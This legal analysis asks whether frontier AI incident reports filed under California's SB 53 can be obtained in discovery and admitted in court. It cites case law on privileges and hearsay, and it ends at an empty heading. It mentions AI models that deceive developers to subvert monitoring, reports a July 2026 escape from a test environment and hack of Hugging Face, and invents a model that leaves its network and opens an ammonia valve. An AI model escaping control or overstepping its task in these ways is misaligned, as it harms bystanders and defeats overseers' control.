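# Frontier AI incident reports and safety disclosures as evidence in court: discovery and admissibility

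## What SB 53 makes developers write, and where each document is kept

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to put certain facts about safety in writing. They publish some of this on their websites and submit some in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

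Someone injured by one of these models may sue the developer, which may well have sent Cal OES a report of what happened. SB 53 lets the state refuse an ordinary public request for that report, but it contains no rule about lawsuits. The general law of procedure and evidence therefore determines whether the injured person can get the report and whether a jury can read it, and the answer differs from one document to the next.

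The law's history helps explain the gap. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53, also Wiener's, was the compromise, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control." According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform future policy. The expected readers were officials, and litigants hardly come up.

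California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law," according to its closing provisions. It gives an injured person no new claim when a developer breaks a reporting rule, since only the Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The injured person would instead sue under older law, such as negligence, and would want the SB 53 documents as evidence.

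### Who has to write

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

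Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report for each new model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. SB 53's fine for failing to report an incident applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report breaks the law but does not face that fine.

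### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to file an incident report depends on a four-part definition. Any one of these is enough:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
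3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if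 a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, which was a late concession to opponents. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, lists the narrowing of certain incident categories "to those that actually result in harm" among the changes made to answer opponents. On the natural reading, then, an intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars in damage can qualify only under the fourth kind, which has several conditions.

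In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A person who sues over an event like that therefore cannot assume that an incident report exists.

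California may soon require developers to report more incidents, and to report them faster. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to bring "a range of loss-of-control incidents" within the reporting duty, CalMatters reported. The expert panel's November recommendations include wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. OpenAI has also asked for a stricter law, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that SB 53 require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

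### The incident report

Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which CounselStack reproduces, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only four pieces of information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A plaintiff's lawyer would turn first to the reasons, because there the developer has to explain why the event meets the definition, for instance that loss of control of its model caused an injury.

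A developer that learns more after reporting an incident may file an amended report but is not required to. Members of the public, including the injured person, can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

Under a separate rule for emergencies, a developer must disclose an incident within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The disclosure must go to an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The rule does not specify a written report, so the only record might be the agency's log of a phone call. SB 53's exemption from the public records law covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services." That wording does not cover a warning to a county sheriff, who would need another ground for withholding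 it, such as the exemption for investigative files.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send copies of incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer will normally have a copy as well. The Legislature and the Governor are certain to receive only an annual report, beginning January 1, 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

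### Internal-use risk summaries and employee reports

Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets and communicates in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential portal where companies file both these summaries and incident reports. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

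The state handles the assessment summaries more tightly than incident reports. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and the state's power to forward documents to other parts of government covers incident reports and employee reports but does not mention the summaries. The developer keeps the full assessment behind each summary.

SB 53 also protects "covered employees" who report concerns. These are employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. These protections do not cover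 contractors, though the November panel wants to add them.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses. In a lawsuit about what a company's leaders knew and when, these updates could be more useful than a half-page incident report.

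### What the developer publishes, and what it holds back

Two documents are available to the public online. One is the frontier AI framework, which sets out how a large developer manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for judging dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the response to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable for a civil penalty.

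Developers publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers have to include little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A company can include all this in the "system card" or "model card" that AI developers commonly publish with a release.

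Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act does not specify when the five years begin, and it does not require developers to file the unredacted framework with Cal OES or anyone else. A litigant who wants the redacted text therefore has to get it from the company, since a request to the state would normally not produce it.

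### Four questions about each document

A court may be able to see a "confidential" document. Courts treat secrecy as several separate questions, and a document can be protected under one but not another.

Under the California Public Records Act, anyone may inspect the records of a state or local agency unless an exemption covers them, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021), which reorganized the act. Requesters don't need to file a lawsuit, but the agency may refuse to release exempt records. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and covered-employee reports because, according to the Legislature, they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." The Public Records Act applies to agencies, so a private company has no duty to answer such requests.

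A litigant can try to compel production of a document through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit, mostly before trial, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and, by subpoena, from third parties such as a state agency. Both California and federal courts allow broad discovery. In a California court, a party can generally demand anything that is relevant to the subject of the case and not privileged, if it is admissible or looks reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. Federal courts ask whether the material is relevant to a claim or defense and whether the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. A party that obtains a document in discovery may not be free to publish it, because a judge can issue a protective order that limits access to, for example, the lawyers and their experts.

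A privilege is a legal right to refuse to disclose information even though it is relevant. A familiar example is the privilege for confidential conversations between a client and a lawyer. In California, privileges come from statutes. Judges cannot create new ones, and marking a document "confidential" does not by itself create one. Some privileges are close to absolute, while others can be overridden if a judge finds that the need for the information outweighs the reasons for secrecy.

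A judge or jury may consider a document at trial only if it is admissible. It must be relevant, and the judge can still exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Lawmakers sometimes pass an evidentiary bar, a statute that forbids the use of a particular kind of report in court, but SB 53 does not contain one.

The most likely objection to an incident report is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that its content is true. Courts distrust hearsay because the person who made the statement is not on the witness stand to answer questions. But the objection fails when a party offers its opponent's own statement. Lawyers call such a statement a party admission, although it need not admit any fault. The reasoning is that a company can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself.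 A developer could not use this rule to put its own reassuring report before the jury.

| Document and holder | Open to the public? | Can a litigant compel it? | Likely privilege claim | Main issue at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report (Cal OES, developer) | No, exempt | No special rule in SB 53 | Official information | Hearsay, unless offered against the developer |
| Internal-use risk summary (Cal OES, developer) | No, exempt | No special rule in SB 53 | Official information, trade secrets | Hearsay, unless offered against the developer |
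| Covered-employee report (Attorney General, federal authority or developer) | No, state's copy exempt | No special rule in SB 53 | Identity of the employee | Hearsay; the employee may not speak for the company |
| Published framework and transparency report (developer's website) | Yes | No need | None | Relevance |
| Unredacted framework (developer) | No | No special rule in SB 53 | Trade secrets | Relevance, unfair prejudice |

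The employee report is the hard case in the last column, because it could survive a hearsay objection in federal court but be excluded in California state court. Federal courts generally treat an employee's statement about matters within the job as the employer's own if the employee still worked there when making it. California courts are stricter and usually want proof that the company had authorized the employee to speak for it, and a worker who reports the company to the Attorney General plainly has no such authorization.

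## Whether a litigant can obtain a critical safety incident report

Someone who sues a frontier developer can probably get its incident report, and the best source is the developer. Cal OES can claim a privilege over its own copy, and a California judge would weigh that claim against the litigant's need. The developer has no equivalent privilege. It could argue that parts of the report are trade secrets or confidential legal advice, but neither description fits a short factual account written for a government agency.

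SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so these conclusions come mostly from older cases about other kinds of confidential records. The reasoning in those cases applies fairly well to SB 53, although a few phrases in the statute give developers some basis for arguing otherwise.

### What the exemption does

The exemption is a single sentence, subdivision (f) of section 22757.13. In the text that CounselStack reproduces, it lists the three kinds of confidential report and provides that they "are exempt from the California Public Records Act." It does not prohibit Cal OES from releasing a report, and does not mention subpoenas, discovery or evidence.

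An exemption like this only removes Cal OES's duty to answer public requests. A litigant relies on the rules of civil discovery instead. Under California's *Government Code section 7920.200*, the Public Records Act does not "affect the rights of litigants" under the state's discovery laws.

Even if this clause did not apply to SB 53's exemption, subdivision (f) would only release Cal OES from the Public Records Act, and a litigant with a subpoena isn't relying on that act. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that the clause limits only "the provisions of this division," meaning the Public Records Act, while SB 53's exemption is in the Business and Professions Code.

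In *Shepherd v. Superior Court* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a public records exemption did not create a privilege. A mother had sued the city of Emeryville and three of its police officers after her 14-year-old son, Tyrone Guyton, died of gunshot wounds. Because the officers invoked their right against self-incrimination, she subpoenaed the district attorney's file, which included witness statements, photographs and test results. The district attorney claimed an absolute privilege under the Public Records Act's exemption for investigative files. The court rejected the claim because the exemption limits only what the Act itself requires and does not apply to other procedures.

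The facts of the California Court of Appeal's *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000) are closer to SB 53, since the case concerned confidential memoranda held by a state agency. The bankruptcy trustee of a nonprofit hospital company was suing Stuart Marylander, a former officer. Marylander blamed some of the losses on the state agency that had guaranteed the company's loan, and he subpoenaed memoranda that state officials had sent to the Governor's office and a cabinet secretary. The Public Records Act exempts the Governor's correspondence from disclosure. The trial judge accepted, without reading the memoranda, that they were privileged.

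The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the act's exemptions "simply do not apply" when the question is whether a record is privileged in a pending lawsuit. It reasoned that a member of the public may request a record out of "idle curiosity," while a party to a lawsuit has a stronger and different interest in it.

Both decisions relied on the litigants' clause under its old number, section 6260. The Legislature repealed that section as of January 1, 2023, when it reorganized the act, but the new section repeats the wording almost exactly. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the reorganization did not change the act's substance or disturb earlier court decisions. *Shepherd* and *Marylander* therefore still apply.

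A California judge also cannot protect incident reports simply because secrecy seems like good policy. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code § 911* (1965), privileges come only from statutes. Courts have made rare exceptions where the constitution demanded one. The California Court of Appeal's *Garstang v. Superior Court* (1995), for example, relied on the state constitution's right of privacy to give private institutions a qualified privilege for what people tell an ombudsman who is mediating an employment dispute. That case might help an employee who used a developer's anonymous internal channel, but it is much harder to see how it would help the company withhold an account of what its model did.

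### Asking Cal OES

A litigant who wants the state's copy would serve a subpoena on Cal OES. Before considering privilege, the judge in *Shepherd* had to decide whether the demand was specific enough, sought material evidence and was supported by good cause. Marylander could give the date and author of the memoranda he sought, but a person injured in an AI incident may not know that a report exists, and the state's annual summary will not name companies. The simplest way to find out whether one exists is to ask the developer in writing during discovery.

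Cal OES would then probably invoke the official information privilege in California *Evidence Code section 1040*. "Official information" means information that a public employee acquired in confidence in the course of duty and that was not already open to the public. The privilege is absolute if a federal or state statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, the agency may withhold the information only if the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice." The California Supreme Court emphasized in *Shepherd* that an agency has no other privilege for withholding information because it is secret.

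#### Does any statute forbid disclosure?

SB 53's public records exemption does not forbid disclosure of incident reports. In a footnote to *Marylander*, the California Court of Appeal expressly held that an exemption from the Public Records Act is not a statute forbidding disclosure. If SB 53 did forbid disclosure, a subpoena for a report would fail however much the litigant needed it.

A developer's lawyer would have a stronger argument under the need-to-know rule. The rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models," although it appears in the subdivision on internal-use risk summaries and seems to be about those summaries. An incident report has to state whether the incident was associated with internal use. If a model escaped its developer's control during internal testing and someone got hurt, the developer could argue that its incident report is also a report "related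 to internal use."

This argument has two problems. First, SB 53 lets officials forward incident reports to other parts of government, with no exception for incidents during internal use, which is hard to reconcile with a rule confining some of the same reports to a few people inside Cal OES. Second, the rule reads like a security instruction. It requires Cal OES to guard against "unauthorized access," and a judge who orders production has authorized the access. The argument is stronger for the risk summaries themselves, which SB 53 does not let officials forward.

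Developers can also point to officials' duty to "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sending a report elsewhere in government. But section 1040 requires a statute that forbids disclosure, and this duty lets officials share a report once they have considered the risks. A judge could still take these interests, which the Legislature thought important, into account under the conditional privilege.

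SB 53's one flat prohibition on disclosure applies only to Cal OES's annual report, which "shall not include" information that would compromise any of those same interests. The prohibition suggests that the drafters knew how to forbid a disclosure when they wanted to.

The position could change if a developer reports under federal law. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then choose to comply with the federal rule. That rule need not require any report to California. Section 1040 covers prohibitions in acts of Congress as well as state statutes, so a federal law forbidding disclosure could make the privilege absolute for any copy that reached a California agency.

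#### The conditional privilege

To claim the remaining privilege, which is conditional, Cal OES would first have to prove that it acquired the report in confidence. SB 53's wording makes that harder. The statute requires a mechanism for developers to "confidentially submit" summaries of risk from internal use of their models. The preceding subdivision, which requires the mechanism for incident reports, omits the word "confidentially" and lets members of the public use the mechanism too. A litigant would argue that the Legislature left the word out on purpose.

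Cal OES could reply that it runs one confidential portal for both kinds of document. It could also rely on the purpose of the privilege. *Official-information privilege*, a chapter in a practice guide, says that purpose is partly to encourage private persons to be frank with regulators. But the exemption from the Public Records Act would not by itself prove that Cal OES received a report in confidence. The investigative files in *Shepherd* were exempt too, and the court still held that the officers' voluntary statements to investigators were not confidential. A developer reporting its own incident is in a somewhat similar position, except that it is required to report. A judge could rule either way, and Cal OES would want to present evidence of what it tells companies when they file.

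If the report was acquired in confidence, the judge weighs the litigant's need for it against the effect disclosure would have on the workings of government. The California Supreme Court's factors for the litigant's need are the importance of the material to a fair presentation of the case, whether the litigant could get it some other way, and how difficult that would be. The judge can read the document privately before deciding, and the Court of Appeal in *Marylander* thought a judge probably could not assess the litigant's need without knowing what the memoranda in that case contained.

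The state's best argument for withholding an incident report is probably security. A report might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, or a method that other people could copy. This concern should weaken once the developer fixes the problem, and *Marylander* supports taking the passage of time into account. The judge could also order Cal OES to remove a technical passage and produce the rest, since *Shepherd* requires a separate decision on each item.

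A weaker argument, though one with some force, is that companies may tell Cal OES as little as they can if they expect plaintiffs to read their reports. The California Court of Appeal quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's view, from the Nixon tapes case, that advisers will not temper their remarks because of "the infrequent occasions of disclosure." A company facing a large damages claim has more reason to be guarded than a Governor's adviser does. But it also has a legal duty to file, and the required contents are so brief that guarded reporting would leave out little.

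The litigant's weak point is that the report may be available from the developer. Cal OES will argue that the litigant should get it there, and a judge may well agree. The state's copy therefore matters most when the developer has gone bankrupt, cannot find its copy or is beyond the court's reach. It also matters when a litigant wants material that only Cal OES has, such as notes from its review of the incident or a report from a member of the public. Cal OES might argue that its notes reveal internal deliberations. The agency in *Marylander* argued that such deliberations had a separate absolute privilege, and lost. The court instead treated the policy of protecting candid discussion within government as one factor to weigh with the others.

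The litigant may still not get a document. The Court of Appeal sent Marylander's case back without awarding him the memoranda, so that the trial judge could weigh his need for them against the state's interest in confidentiality.

#### Who can claim the privilege

The official information privilege belongs to the public agency, and only a person the agency authorizes may claim it. If Cal OES does not oppose a subpoena, the developer cannot claim the privilege itself. The conditional privilege is also lost if an authorized person consents to disclosure in the case. A developer opposing disclosure would have to persuade Cal OES to object, or ask the judge for protection on its own grounds, such as trade secrecy.

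When the state is suing or being sued, section 1040 bars the judge from considering the agency's interest in the outcome. The state therefore cannot justify withholding a report by arguing that disclosure would hurt its case.

### Asking the developer

The developer will normally have the report it filed, along with earlier drafts, internal messages, the investigators' timeline and logs of what the model did. A plaintiff can demand all of these. The logs and messages will often be more useful than the report, which can be very short.

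SB 53's confidentiality provisions do not help the developer much here, because the need-to-know rule and the duty to "strongly consider" various risks apply to state officials. The law does not require the developer to keep its own report secret, and the developer could publish it, subject to its other legal duties.

The developer probably could not withhold its own copy by arguing that section 1040 lets Cal OES "prevent another from disclosing" official information. The privilege protects information that a public employee acquired, and the developer had the information before any public employee did. In *Shepherd*, the California Supreme Court reasoned that people cannot make ordinary information privileged by telling it to a lawyer, and that a district attorney cannot do so by presenting evidence to a grand jury. The same reasoning should apply to facts sent to Cal OES. Cal OES would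 also have to claim the privilege itself.

#### The self-critical analysis privilege

Companies have long argued that the law should protect honest reviews of their own mistakes. They say that if plaintiffs can use these reviews against them, companies will stop looking for mistakes or stop writing them down. Lawyers call the proposed protection the self-critical analysis privilege. It developed out of a 1970 federal case about the minutes of hospital staff meetings, and some federal judges later applied it to reviews of hiring practices and accidents.

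California does not recognize the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California Court of Appeal case, Vibeke Cloud sued Litton Industries, claiming that she lost a promotion because of her sex. She asked for the company's affirmative action plans and its related assessments of its own employment practices. Federal rules required Litton, as a federal contractor, to write these assessments and to be candid and self-critical in them. The trial judge refused to order Litton to produce the documents, finding that production would be against public policy.

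The Court of Appeal ordered Litton to produce the documents. The judges noted that the privilege Litton claimed is not among the 13 in the Evidence Code. They also reasoned that the Legislature knew how to protect this kind of document, since it had protected peer reviews by doctors and other health care providers, but had not protected Litton's documents.

*Cloud* is a bad precedent for an AI developer. It defeats the argument that the government should not force a company to write something and then let an opponent use it, because Litton's assessments were compulsory too. The inference from the health care statutes also works against the developer. *Cloud* was almost 30 years old when the Legislature passed SB 53. Lawmakers had examples to copy if they wanted to keep incident reports out of lawsuits, but they chose an exemption from the Public Records Act instead.

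The decision also helps a plaintiff show that the documents are relevant. The California Court of Appeal said that evidence of Litton's failure to follow its own affirmative action plan could support the claim of bias. Similarly, if a developer's internal records show that it ignored the plan for responding to critical safety incidents in its published frontier AI framework, they could support a negligence claim.

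#### What lawyers can protect

Litton also claimed that its assessments were protected as communications with its lawyers and as work product, which is material a lawyer prepares. The court found no basis for either claim. Even if a lawyer had written the assessments, the company expected the government to see them. The same reasoning applies to an incident report, which is written to be sent to the government.

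Drafts of a report are harder to obtain. The order in *Cloud* excluded memoranda that were confidential communications between lawyer and client, provided the company had not disclosed them elsewhere. An engineer's draft sent to the company's lawyer with a request for advice may be protected on this basis, and so may the lawyer's comments on it. The engineer's knowledge of what happened is not protected, and neither are the model's logs, which the company would have kept anyway.

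### What changes in federal court

Many of these lawsuits could be heard in federal court, either because the parties come from different states or because the plaintiff relies on a federal law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence determines which privileges apply. If state law governs the claim, so does state privilege law. A federal court hearing a negligence claim under California law would therefore apply section 911, section 1040 and *Cloud*. If the claim is federal, judges apply federal common law, which they can develop case by case.

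Plaintiffs often combine state and federal claims. In *Granberry v. Jet Blue Airways* (2005), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that federal privilege law should govern the whole of such a case. Adding a federal claim to a negligence suit can therefore replace California's fixed list of privileges with more flexible federal law, under which the developer can argue for a privilege that is unavailable in state court.

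#### The developer's federal argument

That opening comes from *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck, and he blamed oil from a leaking mooring device. The company refused to produce more than heavily redacted excerpts of the ship's safety committee minutes, and it won at trial.

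The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the lower court to make the company produce the minutes. It held that a self-critical analysis privilege, even if one existed, would not protect voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. Companies have many reasons to do these reviews without a privilege, including avoiding lawsuits. The minutes could also show whether the company knew about the leak and what it did about it, which a plaintiff claiming negligence needs to prove.

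But the court limited its ruling in two ways that matter for SB 53. It acknowledged that it may be unfair to make a company give an opponent "self-damning assessments that the government has required it to prepare." It also thought disclosure was more likely to stifle post-accident investigations than routine pre-accident reviews. An SB 53 incident report is compulsory, and the developer writes it after the event. Some federal courts that accept the privilege confine it to material prepared for mandatory government reports, a condition that would favor developers.

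Later decisions have still made the argument look weak. In the Ninth Circuit's *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Mower* (2000), the railroad wanted to stop a former manager from testifying about an internal study of workplace injuries. The court said in a footnote that it "has not recognized this novel privilege." The parties were from different states, so state privilege law applied, and the footnote is a comment rather than a ruling on federal law. District judges have nevertheless treated it as a strong signal against the privilege.

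Some of the documents in *Granberry* looked a lot like incident reports. Shawn Granberry, a JetBlue station supervisor, claimed that the airline had fired him because of his race, and he wanted its reports of damaged equipment and station incidents. The judge doubted that the privilege existed. He added that the airline would have failed to qualify for it anyway, for three reasons:

- The reports seemed to record facts rather than opinions or self-criticism.
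- JetBlue was unlikely to stop writing them just because plaintiffs could read them.
- JetBlue had not shown that it kept them confidential.

A developer with an SB 53 report is better off than JetBlue was on confidentiality, but no better off on the other two points. This is because the "short and plain statement" of what happened is mostly fact, though the explanation of why the incident qualifies involves some judgment, and because a developer cannot lawfully stop filing these reports.

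The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also refused to protect a post-accident investigation in *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc*, a 2010 maritime injury case. The company relied on *Dowling* to withhold its incident investigation report. The judge found no basis for the privilege in the Ninth Circuit and ordered the company to produce the documents on its analysis of the accident's causes. He also read the report privately and rejected the claim that it was a confidential communication with the company's lawyers, noting that submitting a report to a lawyer for review is not enough to make it privileged.

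The Ninth Circuit's more recent decision in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025) is more encouraging for companies whose lawyers are closely involved in the investigation. The majority let a county withhold entire critical-incident review reports under the attorney-client privilege. The dissenting judge objected that some of the reports did not record a lawyer attending or making a statement, and that they contained information that was already public. *Greer* could help a developer protect a review that its lawyers ran, but it should not protect the report sent to Cal OES, because that report is a communication with the government.

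#### The state's copy in federal court

When the claim is federal, Cal OES cannot rely on section 1040. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to apply it when a city used it to oppose Michael Zeleny's document requests, because all of Zeleny's claims arose under federal law. Federal courts have their own qualified privilege for official information. They also decide it by balancing, but it differs from section 1040 in what the agency has to prove and how the balance is weighted at the outset.

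The agency must make a "substantial threshold showing," as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put it in *Zeleny v. Newsom*. It must submit sworn declarations with specific information about how disclosure in the case at hand would harm significant law enforcement or privacy interests. A general statement that confidentiality is important is not enough. In *Loggervale v. County of Alameda* (2021), in the same court, the defendants filed no such declaration, and the judge gave them two days to produce an internal affairs report.

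If the agency gets past this point, the judge weighs the interests of both sides, using a balance "moderately pre-weighted" in favor of disclosure. A protective order often makes the decision easier. In *Johnson v. San Benito County*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California weighed the interests and ordered production under a protective order. These cases were disputes over local government records, several of them involving the police, and judges developed the tilt toward disclosure with civil rights plaintiffs in mind. A judge considering a subpoena to Cal OES in a suit against a private company might not tilt the balance as far.

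A statute can override this balancing. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), Denver sought the Census Bureau's address records through discovery because it believed the 1980 census had wrongly counted occupied homes as vacant. The trial judge ordered the bureau to provide the records with names removed, only to city employees sworn to secrecy, and only for correcting the count. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Denver could not have them even on those terms. It found that Congress's strong policy against disclosure in the Census Act created a privilege, and such a privilege applies even when the information is essential to the plaintiff's case.

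*Baldrige* gives a developer limited support because the Census Act and SB 53 are very different. Under the Census Act, officials may not let anyone but the department's sworn staff examine individual census reports, or use the information for anything but statistics. SB 53 lets officials decide whether to share incident reports. It is also a state law, so a federal judge hearing a federal claim would not have to treat it as creating a privilege even if its wording were stricter.

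## Whether a jury may see a critical safety incident report

A litigant who has obtained an incident report still has to persuade a judge to admit it at trial. If an injured person offers the report against the developer that filed it, a judge applying the ordinary rules of evidence would probably admit most of it. In a negligence case, the judge would probably remove any sentence about what the developer fixed afterwards.

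### An invented incident

Suppose that on March 3, 2027, a frontier developer called Larkfield is testing an unreleased model. Staff have told it to repair faulty software inside the company's network, but it instead gets out to the internet and opens a refrigeration valve at a cold-storage warehouse in Stockton. Ammonia leaks and injures two workers. Larkfield learns of the leak from the warehouse's technicians two days later and reports it to Cal OES on March 12, within the 15 days allowed.

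Maria Duarte, one of the workers, sues Larkfield for negligence in a California court. Her lawyers obtain the report in discovery:

- Date: March 3, 2027.
- Reasons the incident qualifies: Loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury. The model left the network to which we had confined it and opened a valve at a warehouse. Escaping ammonia injured two workers.
- Description: The model got out through a connection that our network filter should have blocked. We believe a technician had set the filter wrongly. On February 11 the model reached an outside website through the same connection, and nobody was hurt. We have now shut the connection, and an employee must approve any outside command. We are still investigating, and nothing here is an admission of fault.
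- Internal use: Yes.

SB 53 does not require this much detail. A cautious lawyer would probably have cut the sentences about the filter and February 11, which are the ones most useful to Duarte.

### Relevance and hearsay

California Evidence Code *§ 351* (1965) makes all relevant evidence admissible unless a statute provides otherwise. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency in reason" to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case, a definition quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Nikolayan* (2015). If Larkfield denies that its model opened the valve, the report easily meets that test. Statutes keep some other safety reports out of court, including those of federal air crash investigators and California utilities, but SB 53 does not keep out critical safety incident reports.

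Larkfield would next object that the report is hearsay. California Evidence Code § 1220 removes that objection when one party offers another party's own statement. A company can make statements only through people, so Duarte would probably also rely on § 1222, which covers statements by anyone the party authorized to speak on the subject. She would need enough evidence for a jury to find that Larkfield gave that authority. A compliance officer who files the company's legally required report should easily qualify.

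Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence leads to the same result in federal court, and also covers employees' statements about matters within their jobs. In *In Re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), a case about a 1974 Pan Am crash, the victims' representatives used an internal report on the airline's safety problems, dated one day after the crash. The Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge had properly admitted the report as the employees' own statement, because seven of its eight authors were experienced Pan Am crew members.

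The disclaimer at the end of Larkfield's report would not keep the report out of evidence. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Ruiz* (2016) says the rule covers all statements of a party, "whether or not they might otherwise be characterized as ..." A memorandum of the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the Legislature on law reform, quotes a professor who explains that a party will be at the trial and can correct or explain what it said. Larkfield can do that by calling its engineers to testify.

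### What the date and the reasons can prove

The date helps Duarte's experts match the report to the model's logs, but it does not show whether Larkfield filed on time. The 15-day deadline runs from when Larkfield discovered the incident, and the form does not require that date. Proof that the report was late would do little for Duarte, since an on-time report could not have prevented an injury that had already happened. It could matter a great deal to someone the same model hurt a month later.

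The reasons are more useful because Larkfield had to explain why the event met SB 53's definition. It wrote that it lost control of its model and that this caused an injury, which is much of what Duarte has to prove. The report is evidence of those facts, but Larkfield can still dispute them at trial. Its lawyers might say that it filed out of caution, since failing to report can bring a civil penalty, and that SB 53 does not define "loss of control." A jury could accept that explanation for the label, but Larkfield would have a harder time explaining away its plain statement that the model opened the valve.

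The reasons do not prove negligence, because a developer must report a loss of control that injures someone even if it took every reasonable precaution. SB 53 asks whether the model caused the injury, whereas Duarte has to show that something careless Larkfield did caused it. If the warehouse had left its controls on the open internet without a password, Larkfield could also argue that the warehouse was partly to blame.

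The reasons show what Larkfield knew on March 12, nine days after the leak, so they also do not prove that it had notice of the danger, meaning that it knew or should have known about it beforehand. They would be good evidence of notice in a lawsuit over a later accident.

A report of harm from a catastrophic risk could help a plaintiff more. SB 53 counts only foreseeable risks as catastrophic, so a developer that files such a report comes close to conceding that the danger was foreseeable, which a negligence plaintiff normally has to show. If the disaster also fits the loss-of-control definition, a careful lawyer for the developer would report it under that definition instead.

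### The finding about the filter and the fix

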